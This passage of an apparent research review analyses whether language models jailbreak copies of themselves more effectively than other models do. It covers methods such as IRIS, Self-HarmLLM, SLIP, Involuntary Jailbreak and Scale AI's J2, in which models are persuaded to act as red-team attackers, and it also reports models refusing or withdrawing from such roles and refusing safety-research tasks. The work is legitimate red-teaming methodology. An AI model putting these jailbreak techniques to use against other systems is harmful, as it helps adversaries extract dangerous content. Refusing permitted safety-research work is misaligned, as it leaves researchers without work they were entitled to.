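The table looks like strong evidence for self-attack, but the methods differ in more than kinship. PAIR's attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model far less capable than GPT-4. If we write m for how effective a procedure is, including its budget, the gap between IRIS and PAIR on GPT-4 is

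$$L_{\mathrm{IRIS}}-L_{\mathrm{PAIR}}=(a_{\mathrm{GPT4}}-a_{\mathrm{Vicuna}})+(m_{\mathrm{IRIS}}-m_{\mathrm{PAIR}})+g$$

where L is the logit of the success rate. The target's weakness cancels because both attacks face the same target. The left side is about 3.5 logits, and the right side has three unknown parts. Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are better attackers suggests that the first part is substantial even if g is zero. (Vicuna is not a perfect stranger to GPT-4 either, because its developers fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.)

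An ablation by Ramesh and colleagues gives some idea of the second part. They ran the rewriting stage without the final query, allowing two tries per request, and success fell to 68% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4 Turbo. These rates are below TAP's and only eight and ten percentage points above PAIR's (0.35 and 0.40 logits, with standard errors of about 0.4). Removing the final query, whose instructions people wrote, therefore removes about nine-tenths of the gap to PAIR on GPT-4.

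They also applied the final query to harmless text, irrelevant text or a stock refusal instead of the answer that IRIS had obtained. The query succeeded on 44% to 58% of requests to GPT-4 and on 32% to 80% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the method's success therefore did not require the model to write an effective attack prompt.

GPT-4's greater ability and any family effect must together account for the remaining gap, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is rough, however. Two rewriting runs use at most 24 queries, fewer than PAIR's average, so GPT-4 may have been the more efficient attacker. The PAIR and TAP figures also come from a 2023 paper, while IRIS attacked a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. A cleaner test would replace Vicuna with GPT-4 in PAIR, and GPT-4 with an equally capable model from another company in IRIS.

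### A rewrite sent to a fresh session

In *Self-HarmLLM*, Kim, Park and Choi (2025) gave a model a harmful request and had it write a softened version that kept the original intent. A second session of the same model, with no memory of the first, then received the softened version. Each request got one rewrite and one answer, with no feedback to the attacker. The test covered 110 requests in 11 categories and three models, all small or old by the standards of late 2025. The table gives the share of all requests on which human evaluators found a successful jailbreak.

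| Model | Original request | Rewrite from instructions alone | Rewrite with examples supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 20.9% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.6% | 33.6% | 40.9% |

The paper's headline result for the zero-shot condition, in which the model had instructions but no examples, is a success rate of up to 33%. This rate is from the DeepSeek model, which answered 44% of the original requests. Rewriting made it less likely to give a harmful answer, partly because evaluators judged that only 57 of its 110 rewrites disguised the intent while keeping it. The evidence for self-attack comes from the other two models, which gave harmful answers more often after rewriting.

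The choice of judge affected the measured success rate even more than the rewriting did. Kim and colleagues also scored the answers with an automatic check that looked for standard refusal phrases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in the zero-shot condition, this check counted 92% of requests as successes, while human evaluators counted 21%. The model had often refused without using any of those phrases or given a harmless answer.

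Kim and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a model best understands its own response boundaries. Some of their results suggest that ordinary writing skill was the limiting factor. Llama 3 8B produced only 13 acceptable rewrites out of 110 from the instructions alone and 24 when it had examples to follow. People supplied those examples, so the examples can't have added to the model's knowledge of itself.

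A control would have been unusually easy here. Each model wrote its rewrites without seeing any answer from the target, so the rewrites, unlike IRIS prompts, were not fitted to a particular target. Kim and colleagues could have sent all three models' rewrites to all three models. That would have required 990 answers per condition, of which they already had 330. With only three families, the standard error of g would be at least about 0.3 logits, assuming that effects specific to individual attacker-target pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The experiment could therefore have detected a large advantage for self-attack, but not a small one. Without this control, the results show that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B could help to jailbreak themselves, but not that either was better at this than another model would have been.

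### A search that uses the target's own text

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its method, SLIP, is a tree search in which each branch is a conversation where the target writes material in reply to a series of requests. An ordinary program compares this material with the harmful request, chooses the most promising branches and decides what the target should produce next. Three judge models check the answers and stop the search when an answer counts as a success.

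SLIP succeeded on an average of 94.7% of AdvBench requests across eleven models, and on 94.4% of 200 HarmBench requests. On AdvBench, its success rate was 98.6% against GPT-5.1 and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest target on both benchmarks, at 61.4% on AdvBench and 68.7% on HarmBench. Some figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is listed at 98.9% in the main results but at 88.3% in the undefended column of a later table.

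Each success took an average of 7.9 calls, not counting calls to the judges. Kulshreshtha and colleagues estimate that including them raises the average to about 104 with all three judges, or 41 with one. The 7.9 average is also only slightly below those of the best methods that use a separate attacker. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, averaged 8.8 calls, and X-Teaming, in which several attacker agents work together, averaged 9.5.

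SLIP is a self-attack in a looser sense than IRIS. No second language model writes attacks, but a program outside the target directs the attack. If the target refuses the opening request, the program supplies that exchange. When the opening material was entirely harmless, the method needed more calls but still succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-4o and 97.1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the harmful material that the target usually provides at the start isn't essential. The target's text in later turns may still matter, and no experiment replaced it with text from another model.

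Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared SLIP with six other methods. PAIR averaged 47.0% on AdvBench and TAP 65.0%, but the paper does not name the attacker models. X-Teaming averaged 91.7%, three percentage points below SLIP, and did slightly better than SLIP on Claude Sonnet 4.5. SLIP beat PAIR by almost 48 points, but X-Teaming, which uses separate attackers, beat PAIR by almost as much. The results therefore show that self-attack worked on models from late 2025, but not that it worked because the attacker and target were the same model.

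One of the paper's tests of defences uses a system prompt that tells the target to put safety before helpfulness. The rates, averaged on AdvBench, hint at a disadvantage of self-attack.

| Attack | No defence | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SLIP | 94.7% | 56.8% |
| X-Teaming | 91.7% | 65.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| TAP | 65.0% | 41.2% |
| PAIR | 47.0% | 28.4% |

The instruction lowered SLIP's rate the most, in both percentage points and logits, and SLIP fell from first place to third. A likely reason is that the target writes SLIP's material in the same conversation that contains the instruction, so the instruction restrains the model as both attacker and target. A separate attacker never sees the instruction. The result is consistent with the idea that sharing the target's refusals weakens an attacker, but the five methods also differ in other ways, and Kulshreshtha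 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The instruction reduced SLIP's success from 98.6% to 17.6% on GPT-5.1, but only from 100% to 87.6% on an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. A self-attack rate therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model.

### A model that chooses the questions too

The other methods start from a list of harmful requests. In *Involuntary Jailbreak*, Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025) had the model invent the requests as well. They used one fixed prompt to ask for ten questions that a model should refuse, ten harmless questions and a response to each. The model produces everything in a single reply, with no feedback. The journal version (Guo et al., 2026) calls this "self-prompting".

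Guo and colleagues sent the prompt to each model 100 times and had Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the responses. At least one of the ten responses was unsafe in 94 attempts with GPT-4.1, 93 with Grok 4 and 91 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like a best-of-N rate, this measure counts an attempt with one unsafe response the same as an attempt with ten, so the total number of unsafe responses is more informative. Out of a possible 1,000, that total was 853 for GPT-4.1, 752 for Grok 4 and 601 for Claude Opus 4.1.

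OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted the prompt, but they also rejected harmless versions of it, so their resistance may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Several weaker models failed because they lacked the ability. Llama 3.3 70B wrote only harmless questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly repeated the instructions.

The questions also provide evidence on the blind spots Perez and colleagues had warned about. Most models' questions covered the same few topics, above all non-violent crime, and the topics differed only slightly between families or between versions of one model. For three models, Guo and colleagues picked a topic that had almost never appeared in the model's questions and asked the model for questions on it.

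| Model | Unsafe responses on the topic, free choice (of 1,000) | Unsafe responses on the topic, when directed to it (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 67 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 27 |

The models were already vulnerable on these topics, but a tester who let them choose their own questions would have missed this almost entirely. An attacker from another family might have missed it too, because the different families favoured similar topics. Testers can address this by giving the models their topics, as Perez and colleagues did.

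Guo and colleagues showed that a model can produce both a forbidden question and its answer. They did not give one model's questions to another, so their results do not show that a model answers its own questions more readily than those from another source.

### What the missing control would involve

These papers are mainly about security, where a high self-attack rate matters whatever its cause, and none set out to measure a family effect. But Wu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues explain the rate by the model's knowledge of itself, which makes the control necessary.

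For the GPT-4V attack, IRIS and *Self-HarmLLM*, the control is simple because the attacker and target run in separate sessions. The tester replaces the attacker with an equally capable model from another family, changes nothing else, and then repeats the test with the two models' roles reversed. If the researchers developed the attacker's instructions with one model in both roles, the earlier caution about tuned settings applies to those instructions.

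SLIP and *Involuntary Jailbreak* are harder to test because the same model is both attacker and target within a single conversation. A tester could insert another model's text as if the target had written it, but the target might respond differently to inserted text whoever wrote it. The comparison should also include inserted text that the target wrote in an earlier, separate conversation. If that text works no better than text from a different, equally capable model, the method doesn't depend on the attacker being the target.

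The replacement attacker may also refuse to take part, as the Claude 3 models may have in the IRIS tests. Kritz and colleagues faced this problem because they used refusal-trained models as attackers.

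## Refusal-trained models set to attack their own copies

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (J2) provides part of the missing control. Kritz and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, persuaded commercial models to act as red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The models attacked their own copies and, by the same procedure, other companies' models. Some models refused or withdrew, so the study also provides evidence on how an attacker's refusals affect a success rate.

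### The plan, attack and debrief cycle

Kritz and colleagues used a preparatory conversation, written by people, to get a model to agree to test other models. It worked on almost every commercial model they tried, and they used it unchanged for every target and request. The attacker can see this conversation throughout the test, but the target cannot.

Each cycle begins with planning, when the attacker receives one harmful request and one general strategy written by human red-teamers. It then talks with the target over several turns. Afterwards a GPT-4o judge reports whether the attack worked. In a debrief, the attacker scores itself out of five and states whether another attempt could do better. Failed cycles stay in the attacker's conversation history, so the next plan can draw on them. A success counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) only if a second judge, whose verdicts the attacker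 never sees, agrees.

The limit of ten cycles applies to each strategy separately. After ten failed cycles, the software clears them and starts again with the next strategy. In the main experiments of the paper's first version, from February 2025, attackers could try nine strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose conversations lasted six turns, could send up to 540 messages about a single request, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with three turns, could send up to 270. By comparison, Panfilov and colleagues allowed 25 attempts.

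Kritz and colleagues chose the number of turns by running trial attacks on GPT-4o. In longer conversations, both attackers drifted from the goal and succeeded less often. GPT-4o is from a different family than Claude and Gemini, so this tuning should not favour either model's attack on itself.

### Self-attack rates over twelve months

In the May 2025 revision of their paper, Kritz and colleagues had models attack their own copies on 50 HarmBench behaviours and plotted the success rates against the models' release dates. Over twelve months, the rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models.

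The paper does not state whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but percentage points are more likely. With 50 behaviours, each success adds two percentage points, so any difference in points must be even, as all three figures are. Relative increases rounded to whole numbers would all be even only about one time in eight. GPT-4o was also a very weak attacker in the February version, even against its own copy. If OpenAI's models had started at 10%, for example, a relative increase of 66% would have raised them to only about 17%, which hardly fits the abstract's description of a vulnerability that "develops rapidly".

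Kritz and colleagues warn that a low self-attack rate is ambiguous, and so is a rising one. Each new model changes both the attacker and the target, so the plot can't show whether the attackers improved, the targets weakened, or the relationship between them began to matter more.

Their other results suggest that better attackers account for much of the rise. GPT-4o did badly against itself, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, succeeded against it on 97.5% of requests. The best single attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 24.0% in the February version, and the best in the May version, OpenAI's o3, reached 60.5%. These targets did not change, so greater vulnerability in newer models cannot explain the gains. However, some of the difference may come from the final judge, because Kritz and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3 after finding that GPT-4o agreed less well with people.

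Claude's self-attack rate may also have risen partly because the newer version was more willing to act as an attacker. In a summary for Scale AI, Kritz and colleagues explain that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly resisted this role, while the October version agreed to it. That change alone could raise the rate, even if the newer version were no easier to jailbreak.

Scale AI describes self-attack as an overlooked failure of safeguards, because an adversary who gets a model to act as an attacker can then use it to find other jailbreaks. The adversary can therefore concentrate on overcoming one refusal instead of many.

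### Two models that attack themselves and each other

The February version contains a small table that is more informative than the plot about kinship between attacker and target. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attacked four targets, including themselves, on all 200 standard HarmBench behaviours. The rows are attackers and the columns are targets.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
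|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 24.0% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 14.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |

Gemini jailbroke both targets more often than Claude did, by 9.5 percentage points in each case, so in percentage points there is no sign of a family effect. Because Gemini is the stronger attacker, self-attack seems to help when Gemini is the only target considered and to hurt when Claude is.

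Using logits, the double difference from the earlier worked example gives

$$(2.314+1.153)-(1.483+1.774)=0.209=2g$$

so g is about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20 from sampling alone. The 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.50. If individual pairs also have quirks with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, as assumed earlier, the standard error rises to 0.36. The data therefore rule out a very large advantage for self-attack, but not a moderate advantage or penalty.

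GPT-4o and Llama are unrelated to both attackers, so they provide a baseline for estimating each model's self-attack effect separately. Gemini's average lead over Claude as an attacker is 0.46 logits on these two targets. The lead is 0.83 when Gemini is the target, which suggests that Gemini has an advantage of 0.37 when attacking itself. It is 0.62 when Claude is the target, which suggests that Claude has a penalty of 0.16 when attacking itself. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

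Combining the attackers' results also shows no special benefit from self-attack. Gemini alone jailbroke Claude on 48 of 200 requests, and Claude's attacks on itself added 11, for a total of 59 (29.5%). Claude's attacks on Gemini, which were cross-family, also added 11 requests to those Gemini had jailbroken on its own. A second run by Gemini would probably have succeeded on some of these added requests too.

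Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low success rate against itself, 14.5%, does not show that it is robust. The same results table lists three other methods with published success rates against it of 66.5%, 78.0% and 91.2%. Those figures come from other studies with different judges, so the exact gaps mean little, but a developer who relied on Claude's attack on itself would have badly underestimated how often other attacks succeed.

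Sources differ on what this study's 91% figure for Gemini measures. Some summaries give it as Gemini's success rate against itself, while the original abstract, on Scale AI's page, gives success rates against GPT-4o of 91.0% for Gemini and 93.0% for Claude. The results table lists 91.0% as Gemini's rate against itself, and gives rates against GPT-4o of 93.0% for Gemini and 91.0% for Claude. A chart in the same version agrees with the table, so the abstract probably swapped the two attackers.

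The 91.0% is also hard to reconcile with the later plot. Gemini's starting rate on that plot can't have been above about 60%, because a 66% rise from a higher rate, whether relative or in percentage points, would take the final rate above 100%. The later test must therefore have started with another Gemini model or version, or used different conditions.

### The strongest attackers on each target

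In the May version, the strongest attacker against each of the two main targets came from a different company than the target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best against GPT-4o, at 97.5%, and o3 was the best against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60.5%. An appendix adds OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini as a target. The best attacker against it was o3, also from OpenAI, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rankings do not indicate a family effect. Kritz and colleagues give settings for eight attackers, four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google. If all eight had faced each of the three targets and family made no difference, a same-family attacker would rank first against about one of the three on average. The attacker o3 also did well against a target from another family, so its lead over other attackers against o4-mini may reflect general strength.

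The same appendix covers two more targets, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Both were so vulnerable that Kritz and colleagues tested them only with the older attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they expected little further gain from reasoning models.

### Attackers that refused or withdrew

Before the main experiments, Kritz and colleagues compared five attackers against GPT-4o on 50 behaviours. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, succeeded on at most 20%. GPT-4o and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did poorly, for reasons that were visible in the logs but not in the success rates. GPT-4o complied readily but wrote weak attacks, while the June Claude refused extremely often.

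Even the October Claude sometimes withdrew its agreement, most often while planning its first attack. When the software found typical refusal phrases in a planning reply, it prompted the model to resume, which usually worked. Claude's rates as an attacker therefore depend partly on how well-designed this recovery step was.

Other models failed in ways that a check during planning would miss. OpenAI's o3 withdrew only after it had taken part in an attack, and DeepSeek-R1 mistook its own role. Neither failure should be classed as a refusal to begin. A late withdrawal leaves a completed attack to score, whereas a model that misunderstands its role may never make a proper attempt.

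Kritz and colleagues also measured how often models refused the initial request to act as red-teamers, using 40 HarmBench behaviours. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o agreed readily, while the Claude models took much more persuading. This measure checked only the reply immediately after the model received its strategy, so it missed many of the June Claude's later refusals.

More recent studies have found the same obstacle. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests for an automated attack system. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families as attackers and found that only Qwen-3 models complied consistently across 100 harmful requests.

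Refusal counts can be wrong. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which tests models as attackers of a vulnerable computer system, reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet. A later audit found that all 91 apparent refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's interface. None of the four models had refused the task in 400 runs. Researchers should therefore read a sample of apparent refusals before attributing them to safety training.

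### How shared refusals distort the success rate

In an invented test of 100 requests, 50 are easy and 50 are hard to get past the target. Any attacker that makes a full attempt succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. There is no family effect on the success of these attempts, and an attacker that never declines has an ASR of

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=60\%$$

Suppose instead that the attacker is a sibling model of the target and has learned similar refusals. It declines 10% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones, so it attacks 45 easy requests and 10 hard ones. The expected number of successes is 40.5 on the easy requests and 3 on the hard ones. Its ASR is therefore 43.5% over all 100 requests, but 79% over the 55 it attacked.

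The full count makes the target look safer than it is because it treats every request the attacker declines as a successful defence. The restricted count drops mainly hard requests, which makes the target look weaker than it is. Compared with the attacker that never declines, the same records give an apparent family penalty of 0.67 logits under the full count and an apparent advantage of 0.93 logits under the restricted count.

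Suppose an equally skilled attacker from a different family also declines 45 requests, but declines easy and hard ones equally often.

| Attacker | ASR over all requests | ASR over attacked requests | Success on the 50 hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Sibling, declines mainly hard requests | 43.5% | 79% | 6% |
| Unrelated, declines regardless of difficulty | 33% | 60% | 16.5% |

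The sibling attacker has a higher overall attack success rate than the unrelated attacker, although both decline equally often. The sibling would probably have failed on most of the requests it declines, while the unrelated attacker declines many on which it would probably have succeeded. Sharing the target's refusals therefore lowers a sibling's success rate compared with an attacker that never declines, but can raise it compared with one that declines just as often.

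This complicates the earlier prediction that shared refusals would produce a negative family effect. The additive model counts an attacker's overall reluctance as part of its strength, a<sub>i</sub>. If attackers tend to decline the requests that are hardest for their own relatives, the remaining overlap can make the family effect, g, positive. The sibling is still the worst choice for testing the hard requests, where it succeeds on only 6%, and the developer may well care about those requests most.

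### Correcting for declined requests

The simplest correction is to report a range. In the invented test, the sibling has 43.5 expected successes and 45 declined requests. The ASR therefore ranges from 43.5%, if every declined attack would have failed, to 88.5%, if every one would have succeeded. This range includes the correct figure of 60% but is too wide for comparing related and unrelated attackers.

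A tester who knows which requests are hard can narrow the range by calculating success rates separately for the easy and hard requests that the sibling attacked, then averaging the two rates equally, since each group made up half of the original requests. This recovers the 60%, but the estimate is less precise because only ten attacks represent all 50 hard requests. Its standard error is about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the attacker that never declines.

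The correction also assumes that the attacker makes a full effort whenever it agrees to attack, and that the hard requests it attacks resemble the hard ones it declines. Rahman and colleagues give reason to doubt the first assumption. They found that when Llama 3.3 70B completed an attack, the attack was typically weak, because refusals had often filtered out the stronger messages. In such cases, neither the full count nor the restricted count measures what the model could do if it cooperated fully.

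Another option is to compare attackers only on requests that all of them attacked. This makes the comparison fair, but it covers an easier list than the original. The problem grows as researchers add attackers, because each model that refuses some requests removes more of the list. A tester who needs results for the full list must use a substitute attacker for the refused requests or stop the original attacker from refusing.

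### How studies have handled refusals

Studies differ in how they handle an attacker's refusal. In the automated tests for a later revision of *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), a helper model consistently refused to write the attack for one scenario against GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers discarded all attempts at that scenario. This is the restricted count from the example, although dropping one scenario probably changed the overall result very little.

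In Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA*, a fine-tuned Llama attacker tried to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in five conversations each, with up to ten rounds per conversation. The fine-tuning was meant to remove refusals, but the attacker refused three times, always against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley recorded each refusal as a lost turn. Gemini received no message in those rounds, so the refusals made it look more resistant.

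The three refusals probably had little effect in this case. The paper describes them as three of ten possible attack turns against Gemini, but its average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations implies 41 rounds. All four successful jailbreaks in the study also came in the first or second round.

The attacker's refusals were concentrated on one target, Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's own refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, an attacker's refusal rate could depend on the target as well as the request. Three refusals in two conversations are far too few to establish this, and the attacker and target were from different families anyway.

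*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, had a more serious problem: when Claude Sonnet attacked a Claude target, it refused more often as the conversation went on, and the software did not detect the refusals. It sent them to the target as the next user message, so the target answered a refusal instead of an attack. This spoiled the scores for the third and fourth turns. Logging the attacker's refusals and sending nothing to the target would have prevented this.

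### Whether relatives refuse the same requests

The invented example assumes that sibling models tend to refuse the same requests. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this for attack-writing. The closest figures come from Rahman and colleagues, who had Llama 3.3 70B attack three targets on the same 100 requests. It produced usable attacks on 16% of requests against a smaller Llama model, 21% against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 17% against Qwen3-8B.

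The differences between these rates could be due to chance, so the Llama attacker was not noticeably more reluctant to attack a model from its own family. The rates don't show whether its refusals overlapped with the target's. An attacker could decline the same 80 requests whichever model it faced, and those could still be requests that a Llama target is especially likely to refuse. Checking for overlap requires knowing which requests the attacker declined, not just how many.

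Models from the same company can differ in how often they refuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an evaluation involving simulated AI research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused tasks related to safety research. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, as did OpenAI's GPT-5. The tasks did not involve writing jailbreaks, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume related models refuse the same requests. The June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed in a similar way when Kritz and colleagues asked them to act as attackers.

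Some differences depend on model family. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a Llama model that played both attacker and defender declined about 25% of attacks, while Qwen models did not show this behaviour. In the additive equation, however, a family-wide tendency to refuse mostly counts as low attacker strength.

A direct test would compare, for each pair of models, the requests that the attacker declines with the requests that are hard for the target. If the two match more closely for related pairs than for unrelated ones, relatives share refusals beyond what is common across the industry. Researchers could measure a request's difficulty by the success rate of a fixed set of moderately effective attacks, written in advance by models or people outside the comparison. Sending the plain requests wouldn't work, because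 well-protected models refuse nearly all of them.

### Self-attack on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full J2 self-attack test on models released in 2026. *MultiTurnPSB* reports a more recent self-attack rate, but from a narrower medical test. At the second turn, before refusals made the data unreliable, a Claude Sonnet attacker drew unsafe answers from the Claude target 49.4% of the time. The rate was 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker.

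The difference is large, about 0.9 logits, but Claude's greater ability could explain all of it, without any advantage from self-attack. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and about half its attacks only restated the request. With only one target, the comparison cannot rule this explanation out. *MultiTurnPSB* also leaves open whether Claude's advantage would have lasted over more turns.

Attacker refusals also affect which newer models are tested against themselves. Since only Qwen-3 models complied consistently, Rahman and colleagues used three of them, of different sizes, as the attackers in all their main experiments. The targets included the same three models as well as Llama, Phi and GPT-5.5, so only the Qwen targets faced attackers from their own family, including copies of themselves.

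On the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, another standard list, the attacks succeeded 65% to 75% of the time against the Qwen targets, 45% to 84% against Llama, 70% and 86% against the two Phi models, and 61% against GPT-5.5. These figures are averages over the attackers, so they don't show the self-attack rates separately. Even separate rates would not reveal a family effect, because all the attackers were Qwen models.

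## What large attacker-by-target comparisons show

The J2 study's table had only two attackers, one of which sometimes withdrew. A study by Panfilov and colleagues, first released as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), began with more than 500 attacker-target pairs and grew to more than 600, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. They unlocked all the attackers and used four attack methods, with the 50 HarmBench behaviours and the budget of 25 attempts described earlier.

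### What unlocking changes

Unlocking removes the attacker's refusals, while the target keeps its refusal training. When unlocking works, every attacker attempts every request, so the tester no longer has to correct for requests an attacker declined.

Unlocking also rules out shared refusals as a cause of any family effect, which leaves shared weak points and self-knowledge. A laboratory could measure how much shared refusals contribute by running the same pairs twice, once with the attackers' refusals intact and once with them removed, and comparing the two values of g.

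But unlocking a model could weaken its self-knowledge. If a model predicts what its copy will refuse by drawing on its own tendency to refuse, training that tendency away could make its predictions less accurate. So even if unlocked attackers showed no advantage against their originals, the original models might still have one against their own copies. The study also uses closed models only as targets, so its 600 pairs include no Claude model attacking another.

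### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measure general ability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. If c<sub>i</sub> is the attacker's score and c<sub>j</sub> the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta_{ij}=\mathrm{logit}(c_i)-\mathrm{logit}(c_j)$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. An attacker that scores 70% has a gap of 0.85 over a target that scores 50%. If the two swap roles, the gap is −0.85. For each target, the researchers fit a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

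$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{ij})=k_j\,\delta_{ij}+\beta_j$$

The slope, k<sub>j</sub>, measures how strongly success against target j depends on the gap. The intercept, β<sub>j</sub>, is the predicted logit for an attacker exactly as capable as the target.

The study's median line has a slope of 1.73, so the predicted success rate depends heavily on the capability gap between attacker and target. If an equally capable attacker would break a target on 77% of requests, the predicted rate is 94% with a gap of 0.85 in the attacker's favour and 44% with the same gap in the target's favour. A tester who compared a self-attack on this target with an attack by an unrelated model weaker by 0.85 would see 77% against 44%. Self-attack would appear to have an advantage of about 1.5 logits, all of it due to the difference in capability.

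The slope also gives a rough idea of how much ability contributed to IRIS's lead of about 3.5 logits over PAIR, whose attacker was the much weaker Vicuna-13B. With no family effect, an ability gap of two logits, such as exam scores of 73% and 27%, would produce a lead of that size. Without its final query, IRIS led PAIR by only 0.35 to 0.40 logits, which would require an ability gap of 0.2, roughly the difference between exam scores of 50% and 45%. The gap between GPT-4 and Vicuna was surely larger than that, so ability alone predicts a bigger lead for the shortened IRIS than Ramesh and colleagues found. However, the slope comes from other attack procedures, and the shortened IRIS used fewer queries than PAIR.

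Matching attackers on ability is harder when their exam scores are high, because the same gap in percentage points is a larger gap in logits. Scores of 49% and 51% differ by 0.08 logits, while scores of 89% and 91% differ by 0.22. Multiplied by the slope, the second difference becomes 0.39 logits of attack success, which could hide a modest family effect or be mistaken for one.

A single benchmark score can also miss the abilities that matter most for attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlates with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro. A model and its copy score the same in every subject, but an unrelated model with the same total may do better in physics and worse in psychology. Choosing an unrelated attacker with matching social science scores, as well as a matching total, would make the comparison fairer.

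### The zero-gap baseline for self-attack

In a self-attack the gap is zero, or close to it if unlocking has slightly changed the attacker's score, so the intercept alone determines the predicted success rate. Among the 23 targets that Panfilov and colleagues do not treat as outliers, the median intercept is 1.23, which corresponds to a success rate of 77%. A model of ordinary robustness should therefore jailbreak a copy of itself on about three-quarters of these requests, given this attack budget, even if being related to the target has no effect.

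The fits for individual targets put the typical success rate of an equally capable attacker far above 31%, and they are a safer guide than the study's median line. That line has a slope of 1.73 and a constant of −0.79. If the constant is the intercept, an equally capable attacker would succeed on only 31% of requests, which doesn't fit the intercepts of the individual targets. The two would agree if −0.79 were the gap at which the line reaches 50%. The logit at a gap of zero would then be 1.73 × 0.79, or 1.37, which is a success rate of 80%.

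Even 77% is a poor prediction for many models. The table gives the range of zero-gap success rates, calculated from the intercepts, for each of five target families, and how far each range is from the median target.

| Target family | Success by an equally capable attacker | Distance from the median, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2–5% | −5.1 to −4.2 |
| Llama 3 | 14–82% | −3.0 to +0.3 |
| Vicuna | 44–54% | −1.5 to −1.1 |
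| Mistral | 62–86% | −0.7 to +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 79–95% | +0.1 to +1.7 |

A self-attack rate needs a baseline from the same target, because the same rate can be high for one target and low for another. A Llama 2 model that broke its own copy on 20% of requests would be doing far better than an equally capable attacker normally does against Llama 2. A Qwen2.5 model that broke its own copy on 77% would be doing slightly worse than expected. A family average can also be misleading, since the hardest and easiest Llama 3 targets are more than three logits apart.

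The J2 study's self-attack rates were 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between targets as large as those in the table could also produce these rates, even if kinship between attacker and target had no effect.

Kritz and colleagues found that self-attack rates rose over twelve months for all three companies. When a more capable model attacks itself, attacker and target have improved by the same amount, so the gap between them is still zero. If the intercept had also stayed the same, the self-attack rate would have been flat. Something other than general ability therefore probably changed, such as the models' willingness to attack.

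### Looking for kinship in the remaining scatter

The intercepts in the table describe how weak each target is against attackers in general, so they don't measure the effect of attacker and target belonging to the same family. Panfilov and colleagues fit no term for that effect, but their data could still be used to estimate one, because a family effect would appear as a consistent departure from the fitted lines among same-family pairs.

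The lines need two adjustments before they can serve this purpose. If all targets had the same slope, the gap formula would be the additive model with each attacker's strength set by its exam score. But some attackers are stronger than their scores imply, and they will lie above the lines against targets from any family. An analyst should therefore subtract each attacker's average deviation from the lines before examining its results against targets from its own family.

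The analyst should also fit each target's line without attackers from the target's own family. Suppose five of a target's 22 attackers come from its family and each has a true advantage of 0.5 logits. If their gaps are spread like those of the other attackers, including them raises the whole line by about 0.11 logits, so the family effect would appear to be only 0.39.

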